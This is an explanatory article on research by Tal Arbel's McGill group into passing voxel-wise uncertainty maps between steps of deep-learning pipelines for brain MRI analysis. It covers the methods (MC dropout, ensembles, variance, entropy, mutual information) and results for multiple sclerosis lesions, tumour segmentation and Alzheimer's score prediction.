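# Tal Arbel's work on passing uncertainty between the steps of medical imaging pipelines

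## Why a scan-analysis pipeline should pass on its doubts

Tal Arbel is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill University in Montreal, where she directs the Probabilistic Vision Group. She is also an associate academic member of Mila, the Quebec institute for artificial intelligence. Her group writes software that finds disease in brain scans. According to a Vanderbilt University biography, the group's multiple sclerosis algorithms have been used in analyzing the trials of most new drugs for that disease.

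Such software usually works as a pipeline, or cascade, in which each step takes the previous step's output as its input. In 2019 the group proposed that a step should pass on both its answer and a map of how uncertain that answer is at each point of the scan. The proposal first appeared in a paper by Raghav Mehta, Thomas Christinck and four co-authors, including Arbel, at UNSURE, a workshop on uncertainty in medical machine learning, where it won the best paper award. Mehta was Arbel's doctoral student and Christinck an undergraduate in her group. A longer version, *Propagating Uncertainty Across Cascaded Medical Imaging Tasks for Improved Deep Learning Inference* (Mehta, Christinck and colleagues, 2022), added a third application and more ways of estimating uncertainty. IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging published it online in September 2021 and in print in February 2022. Most of it became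 a chapter of Mehta's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Bayesian Deep Learning Uncertainties in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, 2023). According to the thesis, Mehta led the experimental design, implementation and analysis, while Arbel guided the project and edited the text.

### What one step hands to the next

The example pipeline in the thesis is software that predicts how long a patient with a brain tumour will survive. An MRI scanner takes several kinds of picture of the same head, called sequences, and each brings out different tissue. The first step, registration, aligns these pictures so that each point in the head is in the same position in all of them. The next step, skull stripping, removes the skull and leaves the brain. The software then corrects for brightness. After that, segmentation labels each voxel (a small box-shaped element of a 3D scan, equivalent to a pixel) as tumour or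 healthy tissue. The last step predicts survival from the outlined tumour.

If the skull-stripping step mistakenly removes a sliver of brain containing tumour, the segmentation step will outline too small a tumour, and the survival model will use the wrong size. A clinician who looked at the intermediate image might catch the mistake. But Mehta points out that a clinician may not be available at every stage, so any warning has to reach the next piece of software.

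Most pipelines don't pass on uncertainty from one step to the next, and thresholding is the simplest example of how it gets lost. A segmentation network gives each voxel a probability, which thresholding turns into a yes or no by comparing it with a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, a voxel with a lesion probability of 0.49 and a voxel with a probability of 0.01 both become "no lesion". The next step receives the same label for both, although the first was close to undecided and the second was nearly certain. A voxel at 0.51 also gets the opposite label from its neighbour at 0.49 on almost the same evidence.

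In its papers, the group objects to "deterministic outputs", which include more than thresholded results. The term covers any step that passes on a single answer with nothing to show how far to trust it. A yes-or-no mask is one example. An unthresholded probability of 0.49 can be another, because several runs of a network might all return about 0.49, or half might return nearly 0 and half nearly 1, and the average would look the same. The problem also arises in steps that have no cut-off, such as when a network fills in a missing scan. It produces a brightness for every voxel, but the output doesn't show which values are well supported and which are little more than guesses.

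In the journal paper, Mehta and colleagues compare their method with an ordinary pipeline that passes on the mean output. For a segmentation, this is an average probability, which still distinguishes 0.49 from 0.01. That makes it a stronger baseline than a pipeline that thresholds early, and any gain over it has to come from something other than avoiding a crude cut-off.

Arbel also made this case on her own, in the abstract for a talk hosted by CAIDA, an AI centre at the University of British Columbia. CAIDA announced the talk, *Modelling and Propagating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Medical Images* (2021), for the day after the journal paper went online. The abstract raises two problems with deterministic outputs, which are that their errors make clinicians distrust the software and that the errors accumulate over a sequence of tasks. Only the second problem calls for passing uncertainty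 to another program, because telling a doctor where the software is unsure would address the first.

People outside Arbel's group had similar worries. Christian Baumgartner, who works on uncertainty in medical image segmentation, told RSIP Vision's *Computer Vision News* (2019) that fully automated systems would need to measure uncertainty at their different steps to control error propagation. *Leveraging Uncertainties in Medical Prediction Systems*, a University of Tübingen thesis, calls the practice of building medical models for isolated tasks "fundamentally flawed" because it ignores how uncertainty compounds from one step to the next.

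### Errors travel downstream

The group's argument has three premises: errors in an early step harm the later ones, a model's uncertainty tends to be high where the model is wrong, and a later network can learn to use that uncertainty.

The group had run its own test of the damage that early errors do the year before. Patients often lack one of the standard MRI sequences because of cost, time or movement in the scanner. In *RS-Net*, Mehta and Arbel (2018) built a network that synthesises the fourth sequence from the other three. To test whether the synthetic scan could stand in for a real one, they trained a separate segmentation network on four real sequences, using 228 patients from BraTS 2017, a public brain tumour dataset, with 57 more for validation. They then ran that network, unchanged, on 46 further patients, replacing one real sequence at a time with its synthetic version.

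They scored the results with the Dice score, which measures how far the program's outline overlaps with an expert's. If $G$ is the set of voxels the expert marked and $P$ the set the program marked, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|G \cap P|}{|G| + |P|}$$

If the expert marks 100 voxels, the program marks 80, and 60 voxels are marked by both, the score is 120/180, or about 67 per cent. Healthy voxels that both leave unmarked do not count, so a program cannot raise its score by getting the large, easy background right. Mehta and Arbel reported separate scores for the whole tumour, its core, and the enhancing tumour, which is the part that lights up on the T1ce scan, taken after an injection of contrast agent.

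| Input to the segmentation network | Enhancing tumour | Tumour core | Whole tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four real sequences | 68.2 | 75.7 | 87.9 |
| Synthetic T1 | 67.6 | 75.5 | 87.9 |
| Synthetic T2 | 66.3 | 75.6 | 87.3 |
| Synthetic FLAIR | 66.8 | 73.1 | 83.6 |
| Synthetic T1ce | 24.8 | 54.0 | 87.3 |

Synthetic T1 and T2 scans did almost no harm. A synthetic T1ce lowered the score for enhancing tumour from 68.2 to 24.8 but barely changed the whole-tumour score. So the damage depends heavily on which input is wrong and what the next step uses it for.

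Only part of that collapse comes from synthesis errors passed to the segmentation step. The contrast agent reveals information that the other three sequences do not record. RS-Net also segments the tumour directly from the three real sequences, and that segmentation scored 23.1 for enhancing tumour. The segmentation network given a synthetic T1ce therefore did about as well as a network with no T1ce at all. Most of the loss came from missing information, which no uncertainty map could restore. At best, a map could keep the segmentation step from treating false enhancement in the synthetic image as real.

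FLAIR, a sequence that suppresses the signal from fluid, may be a clearer example of harm. RS-Net's own segmentation scored 70.5 for enhancing tumour without FLAIR, while the other network scored only 66.8 with a synthetic FLAIR. But these are two different networks, and Mehta and Arbel say they do not know why the scores differ. The test was also deliberately harsh, because the other network had not been trained on synthetic scans, whereas the builder of a real pipeline could train it on the inputs it would receive.

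### Uncertainty and error tend to coincide

The evidence that uncertainty points to mistakes is broader. The group's main study on this was about multiple sclerosis, which leaves lesions in the brain, some only three to five voxels in size. Doctors and drug trial researchers count these lesions to follow the disease, so a program that misses small ones gets the count wrong. In *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection*, Nair, Precup and colleagues (2018) used scans from 1,064 patients, with 2,182 scans to train a network, 251 to validate it and 251 to test it. For each scan, they took 10 slightly different outputs from the network and computed four measures of uncertainty per voxel.

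They treated thresholding explicitly. The standard rule accepts a voxel as lesion when its probability reaches a cut-off such as 0.9. Their rule added a second condition, that the voxel's uncertainty must lie below another cut-off. Because clinicians count lesions and not voxels, they also gave each candidate lesion $l$ a single number, the sum of the logarithms of its voxels' uncertainties,

$$U(l) = \sum_{i \in l} \log U(i),$$

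and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. They then set aside the most uncertain lesions and measured performance on the rest, as the share of real lesions found against the share of detections that were false.

Setting aside even the most uncertain 2 per cent of lesions improved performance on the rest. The gain came from small lesions, of 3 to 10 voxels, which made up 40 per cent of the total and were the hardest for the network. Performance fell slightly for medium and large lesions, because the network made few mistakes on them and the filter mostly removed correct detections. The choice of uncertainty measure made little difference for whole lesions, since all four measures ranked them in much the same order.

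One weakness of this as support for a pipeline is that part of the link between uncertainty and error comes from lesion size. A lesion's uncertainty is the sum of the logarithms of its voxels' uncertainties. When a voxel's uncertainty is below one, its logarithm is negative, so each extra voxel lowers the sum, and large lesions come out as certain largely because they have more voxels. Nair and colleagues also attribute the higher uncertainty of small lesions to the log sum. A score that did little more than flag small lesions would already find many of the errors. The improvement also held among small lesions alone, so size is unlikely to explain all of it, though size could still have some effect within their range of 3 to 10 voxels.

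The other weakness is that the filter doesn't correct any predictions. The remaining predictions are more accurate on average because the doubtful ones have been removed, but those still have to be classified. A radiologist could do this in a clinic, but in an automatic pipeline the next network has to do it.

The synthesis study supported the same conclusion with weaker evidence. Mehta and Arbel ran their network 20 times per scan and found that the outputs varied most where the predicted enhancement in the synthetic T1ce was wrong, but they saw this in example images and did not quantify it. Slides from the workshop talk by Mehta, Christinck and colleagues (2019) list further studies with compatible findings, including work on sharpening low-resolution brain scans, aligning scans, and screening for diabetic eye disease. By then it was well established across tasks that uncertainty tends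 to be higher where a network's predictions are wrong, although a network can still make errors with low uncertainty.

### Whether the next network can use the signal

The proposal also depends on the remaining premise, that the later network can learn from examples how to interpret a given pattern of uncertainty. In the group's design, this network receives the original scans, the earlier step's output and the uncertainty map as inputs, and it trains on these together with an expert's labels. It needs no hand-written rule such as "ignore uncertain voxels". In the multiple sclerosis case, Mehta and colleagues conjecture that it will learn which highly uncertain regions should count as lesions and which should not.

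There are good reasons to doubt that passing on uncertainty would help. The later network already has the original scans, so in principle it could detect the earlier step's mistakes without an uncertainty map. In the study by Nair and colleagues, the uncertainty measures from repeated sampling were highest around the edges of lesions, which a network given the segmentation can already locate. Uncertainty also marks where an answer may be wrong without providing the right one.

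The uncertainty map may still be worth passing on because it shows how the earlier network behaves on this patient, which the scans do not. Across repeated runs, that network's predictions may vary for one faint spot but rule out an equally faint one every time, and this difference is hard to work out from the image alone.

Training the whole chain as one network would avoid the hand-off, but it requires expert answers for every step on the same scans. Mehta and colleagues set this option aside because such data are seldom available. They also acknowledge, in a footnote to the journal paper, that passing uncertainty from skull stripping to the segmentation of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, might bring no improvement, since the two tasks are not directly related. Skull stripping is one of the steps in the thesis's survival example, so the argument may apply to only some of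 the links in that chain.

Before 2019, there was evidence for the first two premises but very little for the third. In 2018, Mehta and Arbel had left the use of uncertainty by later programs to future work. One earlier paper, on lung nodules, had passed uncertainty between two stages, but Mehta and colleagues judged those stages too similar to show whether the idea works between different tasks. The open question had its own slide in the 2019 talk: "Can we use this uncertainty to improve downstream task?" To show that it could, the pipeline with uncertainty maps had to beat both a single network that did the final task straight from the scans and the same pipeline without the maps.

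## How one step's uncertainty becomes the next step's input

An ordinary pipeline is a chain of functions. If $x$ is a patient's scan and $f_k$ is the network that performs step $k$, that step's output is

$$y_k = f_k(x,\; y_{k-1})$$

Mehta and colleagues add one more input:

$$y_k = f_k(x,\; y_{k-1},\; u_{k-1})$$

Here $y_{k-1}$ is the previous step's mean output and $u_{k-1}$ is its uncertainty map. The first step takes only the scan as input.

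The uncertainty map enters the downstream network as an extra input channel. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue, and an MRI scan has one for each sequence, each holding a 3D volume. In the multiple sclerosis pipeline, the upstream network detects lesions from four sequences. The downstream network detects the same lesions from those sequences plus the upstream network's mean output and uncertainty map. Both are U-Nets, a standard design for segmentation, and differ only in their inputs. The extra channels add very few weights, so network size is unlikely to explain any improvement.

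The other two pipelines join less similar tasks. For brain tumours, RS-Net synthesises a missing sequence, and a U-Net then segments the tumour from three real sequences, the synthetic one and its uncertainty map. For Alzheimer's disease, the upstream network outlines the hippocampus, which tends to be smaller in people with the disease. The downstream network predicts the patient's scores on two cognitive tests, so it has to reduce a whole volume of uncertainties to two numbers.

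### Getting several answers from one scan

All the uncertainty maps come from comparing several outputs for the same scan. The group tried three ways of getting them.

MC dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units are back on when the network is in use. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving dropout on, and running the same input through the network many times, gives an estimate of the network's uncertainty. (Yarin Gal later became a co-author of the journal paper.)

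The justification is Bayesian. Training data $D$ do not fix the network's weights $W$ completely, so a prediction should average over all the plausible settings of the weights. That average is an integral, which is usually impossible to compute exactly for a deep network. MC dropout approximates it with $T$ runs, each with its own random dropout pattern and so its own effective weights $W_t$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\,p(W \mid D)\,dW \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, W_t)$$

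The group used 20 runs and a dropout rate of 0.2, so each unit subject to dropout had a one in five chance of being off in any run.

MC dropout draws all its samples from variations of one trained network. As Mehta explains in the thesis, these samples tend to stay close to the solution that training found, and so tend to understate the uncertainty. A deep ensemble avoids this by training several networks on the same data from different starting weights. These networks can reach different solutions, and each gives one sample. The group trained five networks, and its dropout ensemble ran each of them 20 times with dropout on, giving 100 samples per scan.

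Mehta and colleagues chose 20 dropout runs and five networks per ensemble because earlier studies had found little benefit from more. The methods need very different amounts of computation. MC dropout takes one round of training and 20 runs per patient, the deep ensemble takes five rounds and five runs, and the dropout ensemble takes five rounds and 100 runs.

### Turning samples into one number per voxel

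The next step is to summarise the samples at each voxel. Sample variance is the simplest summary. For a step that outputs a quantity, such as the brightness of a synthetic scan, it is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t^2 - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t\right)^2$$

For a segmentation, Arbel's group computes the variance of each class's probability and averages over the classes. With two classes, such as lesion and healthy tissue, this average equals the variance of the lesion probability.

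Predictive entropy measures how evenly the average prediction is spread over the classes. If $\bar p_c$ is the mean probability of class $c$ over all samples, then

$$H = -\sum_{c} \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$$

It is zero when the average prediction is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. Mutual information starts from the same number and subtracts the average entropy of the individual samples, $H_t$:

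$$MI = H - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

These measures reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from having too little training data to determine the right weights, and it would vanish with unlimited data. Mehta's example is a network trained on scans from Philips and Siemens machines that then receives a scan from a GE machine. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the scan itself, such as noise, and more training data would not remove it. Predictive entropy is high when either kind is high. Mutual information and sample variance measure how much the samples disagree, which reflects model uncertainty.

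Two voxels with four samples each show the difference. Each sample is a lesion probability, and the entropies are in nats (natural logarithms).

| | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Mean output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Sample variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.368 |

At voxel A, every run of the network outputs a probability of 0.5. At voxel B, some runs output a fairly high probability and others a fairly low one, and their mean is also 0.5. The entropy of the mean output is therefore the same at both voxels, $-0.5\ln 0.5 - 0.5\ln 0.5 = 0.693$.

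For voxel B, the average of the squared samples is 0.41, and subtracting the squared mean of 0.25 leaves a variance of 0.16. Each sample has an entropy of 0.325, because a 90:10 split is much less uncertain than an even one. Subtracting this from the total entropy of 0.693 gives a mutual information of 0.368. A little over half of voxel B's entropy is therefore model uncertainty, while all of voxel A's is data uncertainty.

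The example also exposes a limit of predictive entropy. With two classes, the probability of the second is one minus the probability of the first, so the entropy depends only on the mean lesion probability $\bar p$:

$$H = -\bar p \ln \bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

The downstream network already receives $\bar p$ as the mean output, so an entropy map adds no information and cannot distinguish voxel A from voxel B. At most, the map saves the network from learning this curve, which might make training a little easier. The group tested entropy only on lesions and the hippocampus, which are both two-class tasks, so any change in score from adding entropy alone must come from easier training or chance.

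Mehta and colleagues suggest that a network given entropy and mutual information could subtract mutual information from entropy to isolate the data uncertainty. That is true, but a network given the mean output and mutual information could also isolate the data uncertainty, without the entropy map.

Variance and mutual information do add something to the mean output, though they overlap heavily with each other. When the samples differ only slightly, a standard approximation gives

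$$MI \approx \frac{\text{Var}}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

Even for voxel B, where the samples differ a lot, this approximation gives 0.32, compared with the true value of 0.368. Mutual information is roughly the variance rescaled to give more weight to disagreement where the mean probability is close to 0 or 1. A network given the mean and either measure can infer much of the other.

In the tumour pipeline, the group used only variance to measure uncertainty. Entropy and mutual information are calculated from probabilities over a set of classes, but the synthesis network outputs brightness values, for which both measures are computationally demanding to estimate.

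### Why the maps must come from unseen scans

A network has partly learned the answers for the scans it trained on. Its samples for those scans tend to agree with each other and with the expert, so the maps show too little uncertainty. A downstream network trained on such maps would be given few examples of upstream errors and could learn simply to copy the upstream output. On a new patient, its input would contain more errors and higher uncertainties than in training.

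The upstream network therefore has to produce its uncertainty maps on scans it did not train on. Its mean output also looks better on training scans than on new ones, so using held-out scans helps the ordinary cascade too.

For multiple sclerosis, the group had enough data, more than 2,700 scans from 1,073 patients, to give each network its own share. They used 40 per cent for the upstream network, another 40 per cent for the downstream network, and the remaining 20 per cent for testing. A tenth of each network's share was held out for validation. In the 2019 workshop version, Mehta and colleagues had kept only 10 per cent of the data for testing.

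This division uses up a lot of labelled data. It also makes it harder to compare a cascade with a single network that works straight from the scans. The group kept the same division throughout its experiments, so the single network appears to have trained on the downstream share alone, while a cascade benefits from the labels in both shares. If the cascade does better, the extra labels may be part of the reason. The comparison between cascades with and without an uncertainty map doesn't have this problem, because both use the same data.

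Most of these patients also had repeated scans over two years. Mehta and colleagues do not say whether they kept all of a patient's scans in the same share. If they did not, the upstream network would have trained on some of the lesions it later had to mark for the downstream network, and its uncertainty about them would be too low.

The tumour dataset was much smaller, with 228 patients for training and a separate 66 for testing. The researchers split the training patients into two halves of 114 and trained a synthesis network on each. Each network then produced maps for the half it had not seen, so the segmentation network could train on all 228 patients. The drawback is that each synthesis network learned from only half of the training patients.

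For Alzheimer's disease, the separation is less certain because both networks used scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large study that shares its scans with researchers. The upstream network learned from 135 scans on which experts had outlined the hippocampus, with 80 per cent for training and the rest for validation. The downstream network used scans from 865 participants. Boccardi, Bocchetta and colleagues, in *Training Labels for Hippocampal Segmentation Based on the EADC-ADNI Harmonized Hippocampal Protocol*, describe taking the 135 scans from 135 different participants and publishing their ID numbers, so Arbel's group could have checked for overlap and removed it.

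Neither the journal paper nor the thesis reports such a check. Mehta writes in the thesis that the group did not have both hippocampus outlines and clinical scores for the same training data. This could mean that the two sets had no one in common, or only that most of the 865 participants had no outlines. At most, 135 of the 865 people, or about 16 per cent, could be in both sets. The effect of any overlap is probably small, because the upstream network learned these people's outlines and not the test scores that the downstream network has to predict. The ordinary cascade would also gain any advantage from the overlap. Still, the maps for people in both sets would show less uncertainty than the network would have on new patients.

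### Passing on the samples themselves

The group also tested a version that skips the summary and passes on the samples. During training, the downstream network receives one randomly chosen upstream sample at each step, in place of the mean output and the uncertainty map. For a new patient, it runs once for every sample, and the final answer is the average of its outputs:

$$y_2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_2\!\left(x,\; y_1^{(t)}\right)$$

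In any single run, the downstream network receives one sample from the upstream step and no measure of that step's uncertainty. Its input may give voxel B a probability of 0.9 when another sample gives 0.1. This disagreement affects the result only when the outputs are averaged at the end.

Passing samples should help most when the upstream step has several distinct plausible answers. Suppose half of a synthesis network's samples show a spot as bright and half as dark. The mean is a mid-grey that appears in none of the samples and may not match any real tissue. A variance map would show that the grey is unreliable, but not that the plausible values are bright and dark. Given the samples, the downstream network analyses both bright and dark versions, each a plausible scan.

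Maps also don't show how voxels vary together. For example, each of 100 voxels along the edge of the hippocampus might appear in half the samples. If the samples include or exclude the whole edge together, the measured volume swings by 100 voxels. If each voxel varies independently, the differences largely cancel, and the volume typically strays only about 5 voxels from its average. The mean output and the variance map are identical in both cases. Only the samples show how uncertain the volume is, which could matter when a network predicts test scores from the hippocampus.

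To pass samples rather than summaries, the pipeline has to store up to 100 volumes per patient instead of a mean and one to three maps, and run the downstream network up to 100 times instead of once. The number of samples multiplies in longer pipelines. If a second step drew 20 samples for each of 20 inputs, the third step would receive 400. Summaries avoid this growth, but computing them still requires the upstream samples. Mehta suggests that future work could try methods that predict uncertainty directly, without repeated runs.

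Passing samples can also put an error bar on the final result. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) describes a system that reconstructs 20 plausible images from incomplete MRI measurements, runs a segmentation network on each and measures a volume from each segmentation. The average volume is the estimate, and the standard deviation is its uncertainty. Mehta and colleagues used only the average of the downstream outputs and left the effect on downstream uncertainty to future work.

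### Why the steps train separately

If both networks were trained together, errors in the final answer would feed back through the whole chain, and the upstream network would learn to produce whatever output and uncertainty best served the final task. Mehta and colleagues call this an exciting direction, but few datasets have the expert answers it requires for every step, and their Alzheimer's disease dataset did not. Research groups also tend to develop each step on its own, without a particular later task in mind.

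However, a lack of labels does not explain the choice in two of the three experiments. In the multiple sclerosis pipeline, both networks learn from the same kind of lesion labels. In the tumour dataset, every training patient has all four real sequences and an expert's outline of the tumour, so the correct answers exist for both steps. The group could have tried joint training in both cases.

Joint training would face another obstacle even with complete labels. Both networks would learn from the same scans, so the upstream network would produce its maps on its own training data. Its uncertainty would then shrink, which is the problem that led the group to divide its data. A joint system would need a way around this, such as an upstream network whose uncertainty stays realistic on the scans it was trained on.

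Researchers have also built single networks that perform several tasks at once using shared internal features, so no step has to pass its output to the next. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) contrasts these networks with the cascade of Mehta and colleagues, and notes that few studies have examined how uncertainty in one of a network's tasks affects another.

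## What the three brain-imaging experiments found

Mehta and colleagues trained the downstream network of each pipeline on different sets of inputs and compared the results. One baseline uses only the scans. The ordinary cascade adds the mean output of the upstream step, and the proposed method also adds the uncertainty map. An improvement over the scans-only baseline could come entirely from the mean output. Comparing the proposed method with the ordinary cascade isolates the effect of uncertainty, because the two differ only in the map.

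For the main comparison, the group used MC dropout and passed a map of the sample variance to the next step. The map improved the results in all three pipelines, mostly by a few per cent.

### Multiple sclerosis lesions

This experiment scores whole lesions, not voxels. The software joins neighbouring lesion voxels into candidate lesions, then calculates the share of real lesions it found (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of its detections that were false (the false detection rate, FDR):

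$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{FDR} = \frac{FP}{TP + FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of real lesions found, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false detections. Lowering the probability cut-off finds more lesions but produces more false detections. Plotting one rate against the other at many cut-offs gives a curve, and the score is the area under it, which would be 1 for a perfect detector.

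The group's rule for matching lesions is lenient, so a network can score well without outlining them accurately. In the earlier lesion study, Nair and colleagues counted a lesion as found if the segmentation, widened to include adjacent voxels, covered at least three of the lesion's voxels or more than half of the lesion.

Mehta reports these areas for the test scans:

| Lesion size | Scans only | Ordinary cascade | With variance map |
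|---|---|---|---|
| All lesions | 0.8425 | 0.8465 | 0.8643 |
| Small (3–10 voxels) | 0.6704 | 0.6837 | 0.7197 |
| Medium (11–50 voxels) | 0.9768 | 0.9775 | 0.9834 |
| Large (51 or more) | 0.9977 | 0.9979 | 0.9992 |

Compared with the ordinary cascade, the variance map added 0.018 to the area under the curve for all lesions and 0.036 for small ones. Medium and large lesions had little room for improvement. These gains can't be converted into a number of extra lesions found, because the area covers many cut-offs, including some that no clinic would use. Elsewhere in the thesis, Mehta treats a false detection rate of 20 per cent as the clinically relevant setting.

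Adding the mean output alone raised the scans-only score by only 0.004, and even that may come from the cascade's extra labelled scans. A single network trained on both shares of the data might match the ordinary cascade, or even the version with the map. Mehta and colleagues do not report training one, so the experiment supports adding a map to a cascade but doesn't show that a cascade is the best use of the labels.

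In two of the group's three example patients, the downstream network found lesions that the upstream network had missed, and in the third it removed a false detection. The filter that Nair and colleagues tested could not have found those missed lesions.

Mehta and colleagues reported 5,800 MRIs in their 2019 poster on this experiment, about twice as many as in the journal paper, so the lesion results of the two versions are not directly comparable.

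### Brain tumours with a synthetic scan

The group ran the tumour pipeline twice, once with a synthetic T1ce and once with a synthetic FLAIR, because losing either harms segmentation most. The segmentation network trained on synthetic scans like those it would later receive, unlike in the group's 2018 replacement test. The BraTS challenge organisers withhold the expert outlines for the 66 test patients, so the group uploaded its segmentations to the challenge website for scoring.

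The table gives Dice scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the ordinary cascade (p ≤ 0.05 in a paired t-test).

| Synthetic scan and tumour region | Three real scans only | Plus synthetic scan | Plus variance map |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1ce: enhancing tumour | 26.89 | 27.35 | 32.86* |
| T1ce: tumour core | 50.25 | 52.80 | 57.29* |
| T1ce: whole tumour | 87.17 | 86.72 | 88.20 |
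| FLAIR: enhancing tumour | 71.07 | 72.89 | 74.51* |
| FLAIR: tumour core | 73.91 | 76.72 | 79.25* |
| FLAIR: whole tumour | 83.27 | 84.56 | 85.84* |

The largest gain, 5.5 points, was for enhancing tumour with a synthetic T1ce, but the resulting score of 32.86 is still poor. With a real T1ce, the group's 2018 network scored 68.2 on a different set of test patients.

The whole-tumour scores with a synthetic T1ce fit the group's argument. Adding the synthetic scan made the score slightly worse than using no fourth scan, and adding the map as well raised it above its starting point. But the initial drop was under half a point and could be chance.

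In the clearest example of a corrected error, a patient's synthetic FLAIR showed a false bright spot inside a ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities. Without the uncertainty map, the segmentation network labelled the spot as oedema, a swelling of brain tissue, which is clinically impossible inside a ventricle. The map showed high variance at the spot, and the network that received the map did not make the mistake.

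Correcting a small spot barely changes a Dice score, and Mehta and colleagues argue that modest numerical gains can include clinically important corrections. That is plausible, but a few selected examples can't show how often such corrections happen, or how often the map leads to new mistakes.

Besides flagging unreliable input, the map may help by marking places where enhancing tumour is likely, since the synthesis network's samples vary most where tumour enhancement is hard to predict. The synthesis network trained on real T1ce scans, which the segmentation network never saw, so the map could pass on some of what the synthesis network learned from them. Mehta and colleagues do not separate this effect from the correction of errors.

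The MC dropout scores in the table are the same as those on the 2019 poster, so the journal paper extends the original tumour result to ensembles but does not replicate it.

### Alzheimer's test scores

The third pipeline predicts scores on two cognitive tests from one MRI scan. ADAS-13 runs from 0 to 85, with higher scores for worse impairment. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) runs from 0 to 30, with lower scores for worse impairment. The group measured the prediction error as the root mean square error,

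$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \hat s_i)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is person $i$'s true score and $\hat s_i$ is the predicted one. The result is in test points, and large misses count more heavily than small ones. The group also calculated the correlation between true and predicted scores, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none.

| Measure | Scans only | Ordinary cascade | With variance map |
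|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS-13 error | 7.87 | 7.77 | 7.47* |
| ADAS-13 correlation | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.54* |
| MMSE error | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.23* |
| MMSE correlation | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.51* |

The ADAS-13 error fell by 0.3 points on an 85-point scale, which is unlikely to matter for an individual patient. The correlation improved more noticeably. Its square, the share of the variation in true scores that a linear fit to the predictions accounts for, rose from 23 to 29 per cent.

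All four gains were statistically significant. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the people into five groups and tests on each in turn, so they trained every version five times. The reported spread in the ADAS-13 error is about 0.76, larger than the gain of 0.3, but the gain can still be significant because a paired test compares both versions on the same people. This cancels out much of the difference between easy and hard test groups.

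Oddly, the uncertainty map helped more than the segmentation it describes. Adding the hippocampus outline reduced the ADAS-13 error by 0.10, and adding the map reduced it by another 0.30. This may be because the upstream network is less certain about shrunken or unusual hippocampi, a possibility the papers do not discuss. High uncertainty would then be a sign of disease even if the outline were correct.

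### Why the papers give different percentages

In the journal paper, Mehta and colleagues report a gain from passing on uncertainty of 1–5 per cent in the introduction and 2–12 per cent in the results. The 2019 poster gives 2–10 per cent. The papers don't explain the differences, but most of them disappear when absolute and relative gains are compared separately.

When a synthetic FLAIR was used, the Dice score for enhancing tumour rose from 72.89 to 74.51, an absolute gain of 1.6 points and a relative gain of 2.2 per cent. Across the results for tumours, all lesions and small lesions, absolute gains run from 1.3 to 5.5 points, counting 0.01 of area as one point, which fits the 1–5 range. Relative gains, including those for Alzheimer's scores, mostly run from 1.5 to 12.5 per cent, which fits the 2–12 range.

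The exception is enhancing tumour with a synthetic T1ce. Its score rose by 5.5 points, a relative gain of 20 per cent because the starting score was low. That figure is outside the published ranges if they are read as relative gains.

### Ensembles, other measures and samples

The group repeated the experiments with other ways of getting samples and other ways of passing on uncertainty. For all lesions together, the areas under the detection curve were:

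| Input from the upstream step | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | Dropout ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean output only | 0.8465 | 0.8603 | 0.8613 |
| Mean and variance | 0.8643 | 0.8735 | 0.8739 |
| Mean and entropy | 0.8479 | 0.8697 | 0.8650 |
| Mean and mutual information | 0.8419 | 0.8649 | 0.8654 |
| Mean and all three measures | 0.8652 | 0.8792 | 0.8781 |
| Individual samples | 0.8591 | 0.8767 | 0.8771 |

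A deep ensemble improves the pipeline even when it passes on no uncertainty. Its mean output scored 0.8603, against 0.8465 for the mean output of MC dropout. This 0.0138 improvement is about three-quarters of the gain from adding a variance map to MC dropout. Averaging five networks makes the upstream output more accurate, so the next step receives fewer errors.

The ensemble's mean output helped less in the other two pipelines, giving about two-fifths of the map's gain for enhancing tumour with a synthetic T1ce and about a quarter of its reduction in ADAS-13 error. Adding a variance map to the deep ensemble improved results in all three pipelines, so the map was still useful when the upstream output was better. The lesion score rose to 0.8735, the enhancing-tumour score with a synthetic T1ce rose from 29.62 to 33.91, and the ADAS-13 error fell from 7.69 to 7.38.

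Mehta and colleagues see a marginal advantage for the dropout ensemble over the deep ensemble. The differences are tiny, and the deep ensemble sometimes does better, so the dropout ensemble's extra upstream runs are hard to justify.

Variance was the best single measure. Passing all three measures together usually did slightly better, though with MC dropout it did slightly worse than variance alone on small lesions (0.7170 against 0.7197). In the thesis, Mehta mistakenly cites the table rows for passing samples when making this comparison, but the correct rows support the same overall conclusion.

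Mehta and colleagues' conclusion that each measure provides different, relevant information is doubtful, because entropy here depends only on the mean output and mutual information largely overlaps with variance. Nair and colleagues earlier suggested that computing different measures from the same dropout samples might add "no new information". The three maps together may simply be easier to learn from than one.

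Passing individual samples gave similar results to passing summaries. This is a little disappointing for the Alzheimer's pipeline, because samples, unlike an uncertainty map, preserve how uncertain the hippocampus volume is. With MC dropout, the ADAS-13 correlation was 0.51 for samples and 0.54 for the variance map.

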